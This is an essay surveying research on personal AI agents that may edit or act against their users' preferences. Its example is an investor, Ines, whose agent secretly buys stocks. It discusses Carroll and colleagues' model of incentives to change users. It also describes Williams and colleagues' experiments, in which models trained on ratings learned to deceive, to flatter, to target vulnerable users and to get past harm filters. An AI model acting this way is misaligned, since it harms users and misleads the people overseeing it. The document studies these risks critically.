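A person may also have no meta-preference. Ines may never have considered whether she would like to be bolder, and may have no view when asked. The usual remedy is to work out what she would want under ideal conditions, with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing these conditions already requires a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and they would not accept what a calm, fully informed version of themselves would choose. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Ines has a faint wish to be bolder but would lie awake every night with 80% of her savings in stocks, the agent shouldn't act on the wish.

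An agent could help a user reach a considered view instead of guessing at one. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that does this through dialogue. The user comments on a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on, suggests others to consider, and asks about the example for which its prediction is least certain. Afterwards, a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples on the user's behalf.

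In the first of two studies, 21 people judged whether a character picking apples in a simple computer world was behaving respectfully towards the others. The system matched their later judgements with 68% accuracy, against 59% for a version without the reflective questions. In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car, and accuracy was 65% with the questions and 53% without. The second gain is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 27 points. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's judgements did better than either version in that study, at 79%. Even with the dialogue, the system was wrong about a third of the time, which is far too often for an agent to move someone's pension without asking.

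A more basic problem is that the system may have influenced the judgements used to test it. In the interviews, several participants changed their definition of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't thought of. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be one. But participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, so some of the gain in accuracy could come from people moving towards the system's suggestions. An experimenter could separate the effect of reflection from the system's influence by also collecting judgements before the dialogue, and by having some people reflect with a human interviewer or a written list of questions.

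An agent can talk with Ines to help her decide, and then act on her decision. It shouldn't move her money on the basis of a prediction that she would agree after a conversation they haven't had.

### The provider

The company behind the agent may know more than Ines about how cautious investors fare. Sunstein (2024), in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, makes the general case for using such knowledge. He proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers overcome poor information and behavioural biases. These biases can lead people to harm their future selves, and he calls such harms internalities. If Ines's caution is a mistake, having less money at 70 is an internality.

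Sunstein wants a high degree of both personalisation and freedom of choice, because different people care about different things. A system that recommends 80% stocks, gives its reasons and lets Ines refuse would meet this condition. Her agent does not, because it bought the stocks without telling her. She is formally free to sell them, but she can't use that freedom until she finds out.

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while correcting biases. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of that paper, holds that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Mill and Hayek defended freedom of choice partly by arguing that the chooser knows best, and this defence weakens if an AI system would choose better. The worry applies even to honest recommendations. If the engine is right nineteen times out of twenty,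 Ines may well stop checking, and then her right to refuse no longer protects her when it is wrong. Asking her now and then to choose before she sees the recommendation would keep her in practice, but she would lose some of the convenience she is paying for.

Providers also have their own interests. Sunstein himself warns that self-interested actors might use choice engines to exploit the weaknesses the engines are supposed to correct. A provider that earns more from stock funds than from bonds has a reason to conclude that its clients are too cautious. Legal duties can restrain the provider, but they don't make it a good judge of how much risk Ines should like.

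Clatterbuck and colleagues offer providers a more open way to use their expertise. They distinguish proxy agents, which should take on the user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude the developer sets. A developer can offer a menu of tools, as pension schemes offer cautious, moderate and aggressive funds, and publish how each has performed. The provider would use its expertise to design the menu, and Ines could choose a bolder tool after seeing both the $892,000 and the 44% loss. But if she signed up for an agent as her representative, the provider can't later set that agent's attitude to risk as it could for a tool.

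The provider may also refuse some requests. In their examples, a self-driving car should not match the risk preferences of a driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the limit, and a financial adviser need not help a client put all his savings into cryptocurrency. Refusing a request gives the provider less power than correcting it, because the client can still find another adviser or buy the cryptocurrency himself. If his agent quietly buys something else, he is exposed to a risk he never accepted.

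Sometimes the provider has to choose a level of risk because it doesn't know what the user wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the philosopher Lara Buchak's principle that someone deciding for another person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless they know that person's own. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken needs everyone's permission to drive without them, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution also harms people, because they miss gains they would have taken a risk to get. A 25-year-old whose pension is held in cash by default has good reason to complain. But this dispute is about what to assume when a person's attitude is unknown, and Ines's agent knows hers. Under Buchak's principle it should use that attitude, and the objection is no reason to do otherwise.

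### Other people and public authorities

Clinicians, parents and employers sometimes have a legitimate say in edits where the provider has none, but only within a limited area. A clinician can tell Ines's agent that her new medication causes reckless spending. That is a reason to check large purchases with her, but it is not evidence of how much risk she ought to accept when she is well. A parent can authorise edits for a young child who can't yet weigh the consequences, and should hand over more of these decisions as the child grows up. An employer can require the agent Ines uses at work to get three quotes before buying anything, but should not edit what the same agent has stored about her holidays.

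These people may also have a stake in the result. Ines's brother, who expects to inherit from her, might sincerely believe that she should invest for growth. Ruling out everyone with a stake would exclude most families, so it is more practical to limit each person to their own area and show Ines every edit they request. If she becomes unable to manage her money, someone with legal authority to act for her could take over the decision, and would have good reason to start from the 30% she chose herself.

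A public authority has the strongest claim to authorise an edit when an agent's choices affect other people. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) considers choice engines that the law authorises or requires, and suggests that they might take account of externalities, meaning harms to others. A speed limit for self-driving cars, for example, protects pedestrians whatever the passenger prefers. Ines's portfolio mostly affects Ines, so this argument gives a regulator little reason to choose between 30% and 80%.

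A regulator could argue that it is protecting the user from herself, and unlike the provider, it answers to voters and earns no fees from her account. But it has to write rules for millions of people, and Sunstein himself insists on free choice because people differ. A regulator does better when it regulates how people choose. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to US rules for workplace pensions, which require plan operators to show returns over 1, 5 and 10 years in a form that lets people compare the options. A similar rule could require an agent to disclose any departure from its user's stated attitude to risk.

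### When the agent has changed the judge

Sunstein's test for such interventions is whether they make people better off, as judged by themselves. Suppose Ines's agent leaves her savings alone at first and spends two years sending her articles about long-term growth in the stock market. Her fear fades, she agrees to 80% stocks, and she says she is better off. The agent passes the test if we ask Ines after the two years, but would have failed if we had asked her at the start. Two years of articles about crashes might equally have led her to approve of 10%. In that case she would endorse either outcome afterwards, and we can't tell from her approval which was better for her.

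The test works well when the person's aims stay the same. If Ines wants a particular income at 70 and has misread a fee table, she can judge the correction by the aim she already had. Franklin and colleagues describe a related doctrine, libertarian paternalism, as guiding people towards their own goals without changing them. Once an agent has changed Ines's goals, the test gives a usable answer only if her present view agrees with standards the agent didn't shape, such as her earlier view.

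But giving the earlier Ines a veto would lock in her preferences. In the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should avoid both causing illegitimate changes in people's values and preventing legitimate ones. Ammann uses "legitimate" roughly as political philosophers do, to describe the process rather than the result. If two people come to love jazz, one legitimately and the other not, the difference can't be whether jazz is worth loving. Ammann proposes judging a change by how far the person determines it, which includes being able to notice it and correct course while it is happening.

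The two years of articles look bad by this standard. Ines didn't know that the agent was selecting them to make her bolder, so she had no reason to look for the other side or ask the agent to stop. If she had asked for help with her fear and had also read about the crashes, the same change would probably count as legitimate.

The criterion gets harder to apply when someone freely starts a process that they can't direct. A person who takes an antidepressant may begin to care about things that didn't interest them before, without controlling how the drug changes them. Most of us would still accept the change, because they chose the treatment. We might hesitate if nobody had told them about a serious side effect. Self-determination is also a matter of degree, and Ammann's criterion sets no threshold for it.

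Informed consent is a more practical rule. The agent asks whether Ines wants it to do something and understands what would follow, rather than trying to work out and satisfy her true preferences. Since neither of them can foresee every trade, she may consent to a range of possible plans with rough odds. This rule lets her make choices that look like mistakes, and it lets the agent act without first separating her biases from her preferences.

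Ashton and Franklin suggest applying consent to changes of preference as well. If a recommender system could predict how an item would change a user, it would ask her before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. Ines's agent might say: "I can show you material that makes many people more comfortable with stocks. It includes the worst years. Do you want to see it?" Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could get round this by first changing the user's meta-preferences, so that she consents to whatever comes next. Another problem is that nobody can fully understand beforehand what it is like to have different values.

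For both reasons, a single consent shouldn't last indefinitely. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose that after a bad result, an agent tell the user how likely that result had been, for instance 20%, and ask whether she still wants decisions like this one. An agent helping Ines become bolder could also ask on fixed dates, since otherwise it wouldn't ask during a run of good years.

### A proposed division of authority

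The proposal in the table below draws on the arguments above but goes further than any one of them. It assumes an adult user with capacity. For a young child, or an adult who has lost capacity, a parent or legal representative would take the user's place, within the limits already described.

| Kind of edit | Example | Who may authorise it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fix | Correcting Ines's planned retirement age from 60 to 67 | The agent, if it tells her and she can reject the change | Evidence can settle the matter without any view about what she should want |
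| Self-requested restraint | Waiting 14 days before carrying out a panicked sale | The earlier user, for a stated trigger and a limited time; the present user can cancel after the same delay | She knows her own pattern, but she may have new reasons that she couldn't foresee |
| Unrequested correction | Moving her from 30% to 80% stocks | The present user, after seeing the proposal and its worst case; a provider or public authority may set outer limits but may not substitute its own choice within them | Her behaviour can't show whether her caution is a mistake, and she bears most of the loss |
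| Change of values | Helping her become comfortable with risk | The user, by consent beforehand and at fixed dates afterwards, with some of the information coming from a source other than the agent; nobody else on her behalf | Once she has changed, her approval may be a product of the edit |

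## Choosing what the agent is trained to maximise

The table above assumes that somebody proposes each edit, but nobody proposed that Alice's assistant soothe her. Training strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, which can include changing the person who gives the reward. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model to work out when this happens and whether a better objective would prevent it.

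### Preferences that the agent can change

Engineers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R scores each step. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest total score over a number of steps called the horizon. R stays the same throughout, which for a personal assistant amounts to assuming that the user's preferences never change.

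A dynamic-reward Markov decision process drops the assumption that the user's reward function is fixed. It adds a variable θ for the user's frame of mind, and each θ has its own reward function, Rθ. The agent's action can change both the world and the user, so T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from state s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′. Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state" rather than a set of preferences, because the rewards that developers learn from ratings and choices also reflect moods, beliefs and biases.

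The agent can choose to do nothing, and the baseline for influence is how the user's frames of mind would develop if it did nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence the user if every policy that maximises it moves the user's future frames of mind away from that baseline. This definition includes side effects, so an agent can have such an incentive even if nothing in its training refers to the user's preferences.

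Suppose a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. The developer scores each step by the preferences Bob has at the start of that step, then adds up the scores. Bob's original preferences give 10 points to a step without conspiracy material and −100 to a step with it. Once the material has changed him, his preferences give −100 to a step without it and +100 to a step with it.

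| Horizon | Leave Bob alone | Show him the material at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 steps | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Influence begins to pay at the third step. Over n steps it earns 100n − 200, against 10n for leaving him alone, so its lead grows by 90 points with every further step. The original Bob's objection counts only once, while the changed Bob's approval counts at every step after that. (One passage in the paper's appendix lists this as a case where influence is best at any horizon, but the payoffs and the main text both put the threshold at three steps.)

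Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result, their Theorem 1. It applies when there are finitely many states, no chance events and only two possible frames of mind, and when the change from θ to θ′ is permanent. Let r̄ be the average score per step over an endless run, s₀ the starting state and s′ the state just after the agent has changed the user. If some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ) > ε,

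where ε is positive and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never change the user, then at any sufficiently long horizon every best policy changes the user. In words, if the changed user can be kept more satisfied on average than the original user ever could be, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile.

The proof works because changing the user takes a fixed number of steps and causes a fixed loss of points. As the number of steps grows, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, but the gain per step does not. A smaller gain only delays the result. If the changed Bob gave 20 points instead of 100 to each step with conspiracy material, the gain from influence would first outweigh the loss at the thirteenth step.

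Even if the scores are right, their sum shows that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the changed one. In another of the paper's examples, the original user gives 5 points to a step in which the agent leaves her alone and 0 to a step in which it influences her. The changed user gives 25 and 20. Both would rather be left alone. Over two steps, leaving her alone earns 10, while influencing her first and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 25 = 25. The agent therefore acts against the wishes of both versions of the user, because the changed one gives higher scores to everything.

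Letting Bob state his objection more strongly doesn't solve this. He could raise it from −100 to −10,000 so that the agent no longer gains by influencing him over a long horizon. But the changed Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two versions of Bob could keep doing this forever.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences score each step.

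| Objective | Whose preferences count | What the agent maximises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | The total, with each step scored by the preferences she has then | It can pay to turn her into someone who is easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | The total, with every step scored in retrospect | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so influence is even more attractive |
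| Initial reward | The user's at the start | The total, with every step scored by her first preferences | It can cause lock-in, or leave her miserable by her later preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the agent | The total, scored by the preferences likely at each step under inaction | It gives up on helping her improve on her natural course, and can still reward influence |
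| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment | The real-time total, but only among policies that leave the course of her preferences unchanged | The agent may be able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's now | The score of the next step alone | Some influence pays immediately, and the agent can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set, θ*, that the developer considers correct | The total, with every step scored by θ* | Somebody has to choose θ*, and the agent may still move her away from it |
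| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | No total; it looks for a policy that none of these sets scores below inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Several of these roughly resemble methods already in use, depending on what counts as a step. Training a recommender system on engagement over many steps is close to maximising real-time reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots, people compare finished responses. This resembles final reward, because a response may have changed the rater's mind by the time she judges it. If a whole response counts as one step, RLHF also resembles myopic reward. An assistant that asked Ines for her preferences once and then planned years of conversations around the answers would be maximising something like initial reward.

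Whether initial reward protects Bob depends on when the developer first records his preferences. If the developer records them before he becomes a conspiracy theorist, the agent leaves him alone because it gains nothing from his later approval. If something else has already made him a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one. The agent would then influence him back if he returned to his old views by chance.

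This is lock-in, and it can occur in harmless settings too. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot run a kitchen together. They suppose that doing a task makes the player enjoy it more. A player who at first likes only delivering plates picks up an onion because it is on the way and would raise the team's score. Putting it in a pot would move her tastes halfway towards onions. A robot maximising her initial preferences has a reason to block her, because the onion work she would then choose has no value under those preferences. A robot maximising real-time reward might instead block the plates until she learned to like onions, because each dish needs three onions and only one plate.

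Retraining the agent on the user's latest preferences may not free her from its influence, just as it may not free Bob. Retraining helps only if her preferences have changed despite the agent, and an agent that maximises initial reward may have been preventing them from changing.

An agent can also satisfy someone's initial preferences by changing them. In the paper's poet example, Derek is ambitious and wants to become a poet, but he would be unhappy as one. The best policy by his initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep encouraging him. The agent keeps encouraging him even though every step scores −10 by the preferences he then has.

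Charlie's case is more contrived, but it shows the mechanism clearly. He wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. The agent can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but he is anxious and still short of his new target. His own score for the day falls from −1 to −5.

No objective that ignores influence is safe in all of the paper's examples. An agent trained to maximise real-time or final reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. One trained on final, initial, natural shifts or myopic reward pushes Derek into poetry. Agents trained on constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD avoid both outcomes, but only by doing nothing. Privileged reward depends on which preferences the developer picks, so the developer still has to identify what a person really wants, which is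 difficult.

A cleverer formula can't fully solve this. Carroll and colleagues show why by retelling Bob's story with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would want once she had more energy. Her payoffs and transitions are the same as Bob's, so an objective that depends only on these numbers must treat the two cases alike.

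Information outside these numbers could distinguish the two cases. Diana may have signed up for the trainer because she wanted nudges when tired, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. The model can't represent this difference directly because its reward functions score actions and states but not changes from one frame of mind to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future versions should score these changes, so that meta-preferences count explicitly. A developer could then build the consent rule for changes of value into the objective by giving a large penalty to a change that the user had refused in advance.

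### Changing how far ahead the agent plans

Bob's agent leaves him alone when it plans only one or two steps ahead, so an obvious remedy is to limit how far ahead agents plan. An agent that plans for three steps can't learn a form of influence that takes ten. If a form of influence is short enough to learn but reduces reward at first, the agent may not have time to make up the loss.

An agent trained with a short horizon also ignores harm that comes later. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a higher score at once, but the user becomes disillusioned and gives lower scores from then on. An agent that considers only the next step will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They worry that a longer horizon might also let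 a system learn to make people addicted, which takes more steps and is rewarded later.

Influencing the user can even become worthwhile for the agent and then stop being so as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward eventually turning negative.

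| Horizon | Leave the user alone | Influence her | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 | Leave her alone |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 | Influence her |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 | Influence her |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 | Leave her alone |

A developer who saw an agent influence its user when planning ten steps ahead could remove that influence by having the agent plan five or sixteen steps ahead instead. But to choose those numbers, she would have to know in advance how the user would respond. A real assistant could also influence its user in many ways, each with its own thresholds, so a horizon that rules out one kind of influence may make another worthwhile for the agent.

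It isn't always obvious how far ahead a system effectively plans. For example, a recommender may choose one video at a time, picking whichever it predicts will lead to the longest watch time over the whole session. This looks short-sighted, but that watch time also depends on which videos the system shows later. Each time the developer retrains the predictor on new sessions, it takes better account of those later choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as explicit long-term planning. In practice, prediction errors, changing users and filters that add variety to recommendations may weaken the effect.

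The same could happen if a developer trained an assistant to make each reply raise the chance that the user still subscribes next month. The developer might describe this as training on single replies, but the training would reward anything in a reply that made the user more dependent on the assistant a month later.

### Help that every version of the user would accept

Carroll and colleagues also try a different approach. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every frame of mind the user could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

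EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction) for every θ,

where EUθ is the expected total when Rθ scores every step. ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, picks a policy that passes this test and that can't be improved for one version of the user without making it worse for another. The test never adds one version's points to another's, so a version that gives high scores to everything gains no advantage.

Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the agent can encourage either choice. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but both of them, and Taylor now, think that staying undecided is worst. The agent is therefore allowed to encourage either career.

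Carroll and colleagues also use this test to answer the worry that an agent can't help anyone until somebody defines the best outcome. The test requires only that every version of Taylor prefer the help to no help, so nobody has to decide whether Taylor should cook or teach, or settle in general which kinds of influence are legitimate. The test also allows influence, which matters for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, since people use these partly because they want to change.

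So little passes because any version of the user can veto the agent's help, while inaction is the standard of comparison and passes automatically. In Bob's case, over three steps, his original preferences give inaction 30 and constant influence −300, and his changed preferences give inaction −300 and influence 300. Influence fails because the original Bob objects to it. The changed Bob objects just as strongly to inaction, but his objection has no effect.

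Under the strict test, the more people the user might become, the more possible vetoes there are. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse when she asks for burgers. She wants this help now, but the assistant could soothe her until she became a contented Alice who loved fast food and would object to the refusals. The test lets that future Alice block the assistant from following its instructions, even though she doesn't exist yet and might never exist if the assistant followed them.

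The test can also approve things that look wrong, such as the agent making Charlie more anxious about dehydration, since every version of him would rather he drank two units of water than one. Carroll and colleagues call this result hard to assess. I think most people would object, because the agent gets Charlie to his goal by frightening him, and he feels worse every day.

If only inaction passes, Carroll and colleagues say this may be a reason to ask whether the system should exist. The alternative is to decide which influence is acceptable and accept the risk of being wrong. A developer can limit what the agent does so that there are fewer kinds of influence to judge. An agent that reorders Alice's groceries from a list she wrote has few ways to change her, so even real-time reward would do little damage. An agent that also discusses her worries every evening has many more, and a developer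 should not train it on the same measure of satisfaction without first deciding which changes in her are acceptable.

### What happens when developers train on user ratings

The formal results concern the best possible policy, which a real training run may never find. Researchers have therefore trained systems to see whether they learn to exploit the people who rate them. Earlier simulations of recommender systems had shown that training on user feedback can create incentives for harmful influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested for the same effect in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

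The researchers started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation, and the researchers turned especially good and bad ratings into thumbs up and thumbs down. They then trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. The conversations began from about 128,000 situations of four kinds.

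| Setting | Situations | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | 76,800 | Supporting a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use | To encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a ticket | 12,800 | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | 25,600 | The user taking the action and enjoying it at first | To play down the risks so that more users took it |
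| Political questions | 12,800 | Agreeing with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Before training, only the advice setting showed much of it, though the political setting showed some sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user). Williams and colleagues found similar effects in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the result wasn't limited to Llama.

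The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case, because the user acts on what the model says and the action changes how the user rates the rest of the conversation. The other settings are simpler. In the therapy chats, the user already wants the drug and the model learns to approve, while in the booking chats, the user is mistaken about a fact. None of the settings follows a user over months to see whether her preferences change. The experiment is strong evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to exploit the person giving them, but weaker evidence that it teaches a model to change that person's preferences.

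Williams and colleagues found harmful behaviour even with very short planning horizons of one exchange in the therapy and political chats and two in the other two settings. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the behaviour didn't get much worse. This doesn't refute the prediction that longer horizons make more kinds of influence worthwhile, because the training method may have been too weak to find them.

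### Targeting a few users

In the therapy setting, most real users would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. One group had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The others seemed independent and did not reward it.

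Even when only 2% of users belonged to the vulnerable group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It earned the highest total reward by treating the two groups differently. The model didn't need descriptions that called a user gullible, because it could tell the groups apart by other differences.

This result matters more for a personal agent than for a general chatbot. A model trained on feedback from paid raters usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A personal agent has a preference model of its user, and a note in it that she is lonely or rarely checks the agent's claims could help the agent serve her better or exploit her. Williams and colleagues warn that memory features could provide such cues, and they expect worse effects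 if a company trains a separate version of the model for each user.

All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic, because the risky action always turned out well. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many real users would reward harmful replies, but the 2% result means the share needn't be large. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people, by Wen and coauthors, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right. The stakes in that study were lower, and the raters weren't the model's own users.

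### Why the obvious fixes fell short

One attempted remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, the model in the therapy setting still learned much of the harmful behaviour.

The other remedy was to filter the conversations before training, using a second language model to remove those it classified as harmful. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one that scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2, and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour, even from the borderline conversations that the filter let through.

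In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for the user to detect than a lie, which she will discover at the airport. If the model talks her out of going, she may never learn that the booking tool failed, and may believe that staying home was her own decision.

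Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues had a model trained with 10% vulnerable users write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes misreading her situation to do so. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. These passages show that developers shouldn't treat a caring explanation as evidence of good advice, but they don't prove that the model meant to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answer.

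Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language missed most of the change. When 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety training improved the model's scores without making the therapy chats much safer, so a developer relying on the tests could have wrongly concluded that the safety training had worked.

Williams and colleagues conclude that a developer needs to inspect the model's replies in the kinds of conversation the model was trained on, because other test questions may lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. A language model can help when the harm is obvious, as in the therapy chats, but may miss subtler steering. Companies rarely share their users' conversations, so the developer that chose the reward is usually the only one able to make this check.

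## Testing whether the agent represents its user

Even if a developer has found no sign of steering in the agent's replies, the agent may choose differently from its user. The easiest check is to ask the user whether the agent represents her. But she can only judge the answers she has seen, and she may approve of an answer she wouldn't have given herself.

### Twelve people who approved of their agents

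For *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) recruited 12 people in the UK to help design agents that would represent them in decisions about household energy. Each person filled in a survey about their values, personality, home and household. GPT-5 turned the answers into a short description of the person, which served as the agent's preference model. In an interview of about an hour, the person corrected this description, responded to three invented energy scenarios and commented on the agent's responses to the same scenarios. If the agent's responses differed too much from the person's, the person's comments were added to the description and the agent tried again.

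The participants then completed a survey with five new scenarios, and Fell had the agents respond to these separately. In the same survey, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. None had seen how their agent responded to the new scenarios.

Those responses didn't justify so much confidence. Some agents took the same side as their user every time, while others almost never did. Strong support from one and strong opposition from the other occurred only once, but milder disagreement was common. The agents also differed from the people in consistent ways:

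- **More uniform.** When a scenario asked for a number, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale.
- **More decisive.** People sometimes chose "neither". The agents never did, and they more often expressed strong support or opposition.
- **More abstract.** The agents appealed to principles such as choice and transparency, while people mentioned family members or a TV show they wanted to watch. One participant opposed a proposal because a sick child might be left in the cold. The agent supported it, provided there were safeguards.

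The errors could also be one-sided. One scenario was a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. These people worried about needing the car urgently. The interviews hadn't covered car charging, so the agents had no personal information to use and argued from the benefits to the grid.

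The agents did best on questions where the participants largely agreed with one another. This is weak evidence that each agent represents its user, because an agent built for somebody else would have done nearly as well on those questions.

### Why people approved, and who moved

Fell calls the design process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several reasons why it produced so much approval. The interviewer kept refining the agent when it gave poor answers, so most participants had seen good ones by the end. People also tend to accept general statements as personal when they are presented that way, as with horoscopes. Watching the agent being tailored to them may have strengthened this tendency, known as the Barnum effect. Participants had helped build the agent, so they may have wanted it to succeed, and they seemed to give its successes more weight than its failures. Some may also have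 liked an agent that made them sound more considerate.

One participant wanted a discounted tariff for poorer households to depend on the time of day, partly to discourage people from sitting in front of the TV. The agent pointed out that these households might find it hard to change when they use electricity. The participant accepted this and said that the agent had cleverly captured everything they would want. Another participant opposed automated control of appliances, but realised after reading the agent's response that his real objection was to control by a third party.

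Both may have ended up with better-considered views. But, as in Blair and colleagues' study, agreement after they saw the system's suggestions doesn't show that the system had represented them, especially on an unfamiliar subject like energy tariffs. A fair test therefore has to record the user's answer before she sees the agent's.

The study is small and mainly qualitative, and Fell warns against using its numbers to estimate how common these patterns are. The study used one model and didn't measure how often participants would have contradicted their own answers, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. It also had no comparison group whose agents were built without their help. It therefore shows that people can approve of an agent that represents them poorly, but not that taking part in the design caused their approval.

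### How much personal data adds

A much larger study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), measured how much better a model predicts people's responses when it has information about them. The researchers ran 19 studies with 1,784 people in the US who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. They gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 and asked it to respond as that person would, calling the result a digital twin. They then compared the twins with the people on 164 new outcomes, such as whether someone would apply for a particular job.

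The accuracy score measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the twin scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, just random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
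| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers, including those facts | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers score. Adding hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 compared with using basic facts such as age, income and religion alone, and that difference could easily be chance.

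The correlation improved more, because the extra data helped the model rank people. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their backgrounds might predict 3 for both. With the full data, it might predict 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point off for each person. A pollster may find the ranking useful, but a proxy agent has to predict one person's answer correctly.

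Better models may not fix this, because the 500 answers may contain too little information. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data and up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. An agent with years of a user's messages might have more relevant evidence, but Peng and colleagues didn't test that.

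### Biases that the agent drops or adds

The twins were also more rational than the people they represented. They tended to answer correctly factual questions that people got wrong, and their answers more often reflected good quantitative judgement. They didn't show the compromise effect, the tendency to choose an option because it lies between two extremes. In a newly designed experiment, they also didn't show the default effect, the tendency to keep the option that is already selected.

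An agent may therefore drop its user's biases without being told to. Ines's agent might put more of her savings into stocks because the model tends to give the textbook answer for a 35-year-old. Nobody would have proposed the change to her, and her recorded preferences would still be cautious. Only comparing her choices with the agent's would reveal the change.

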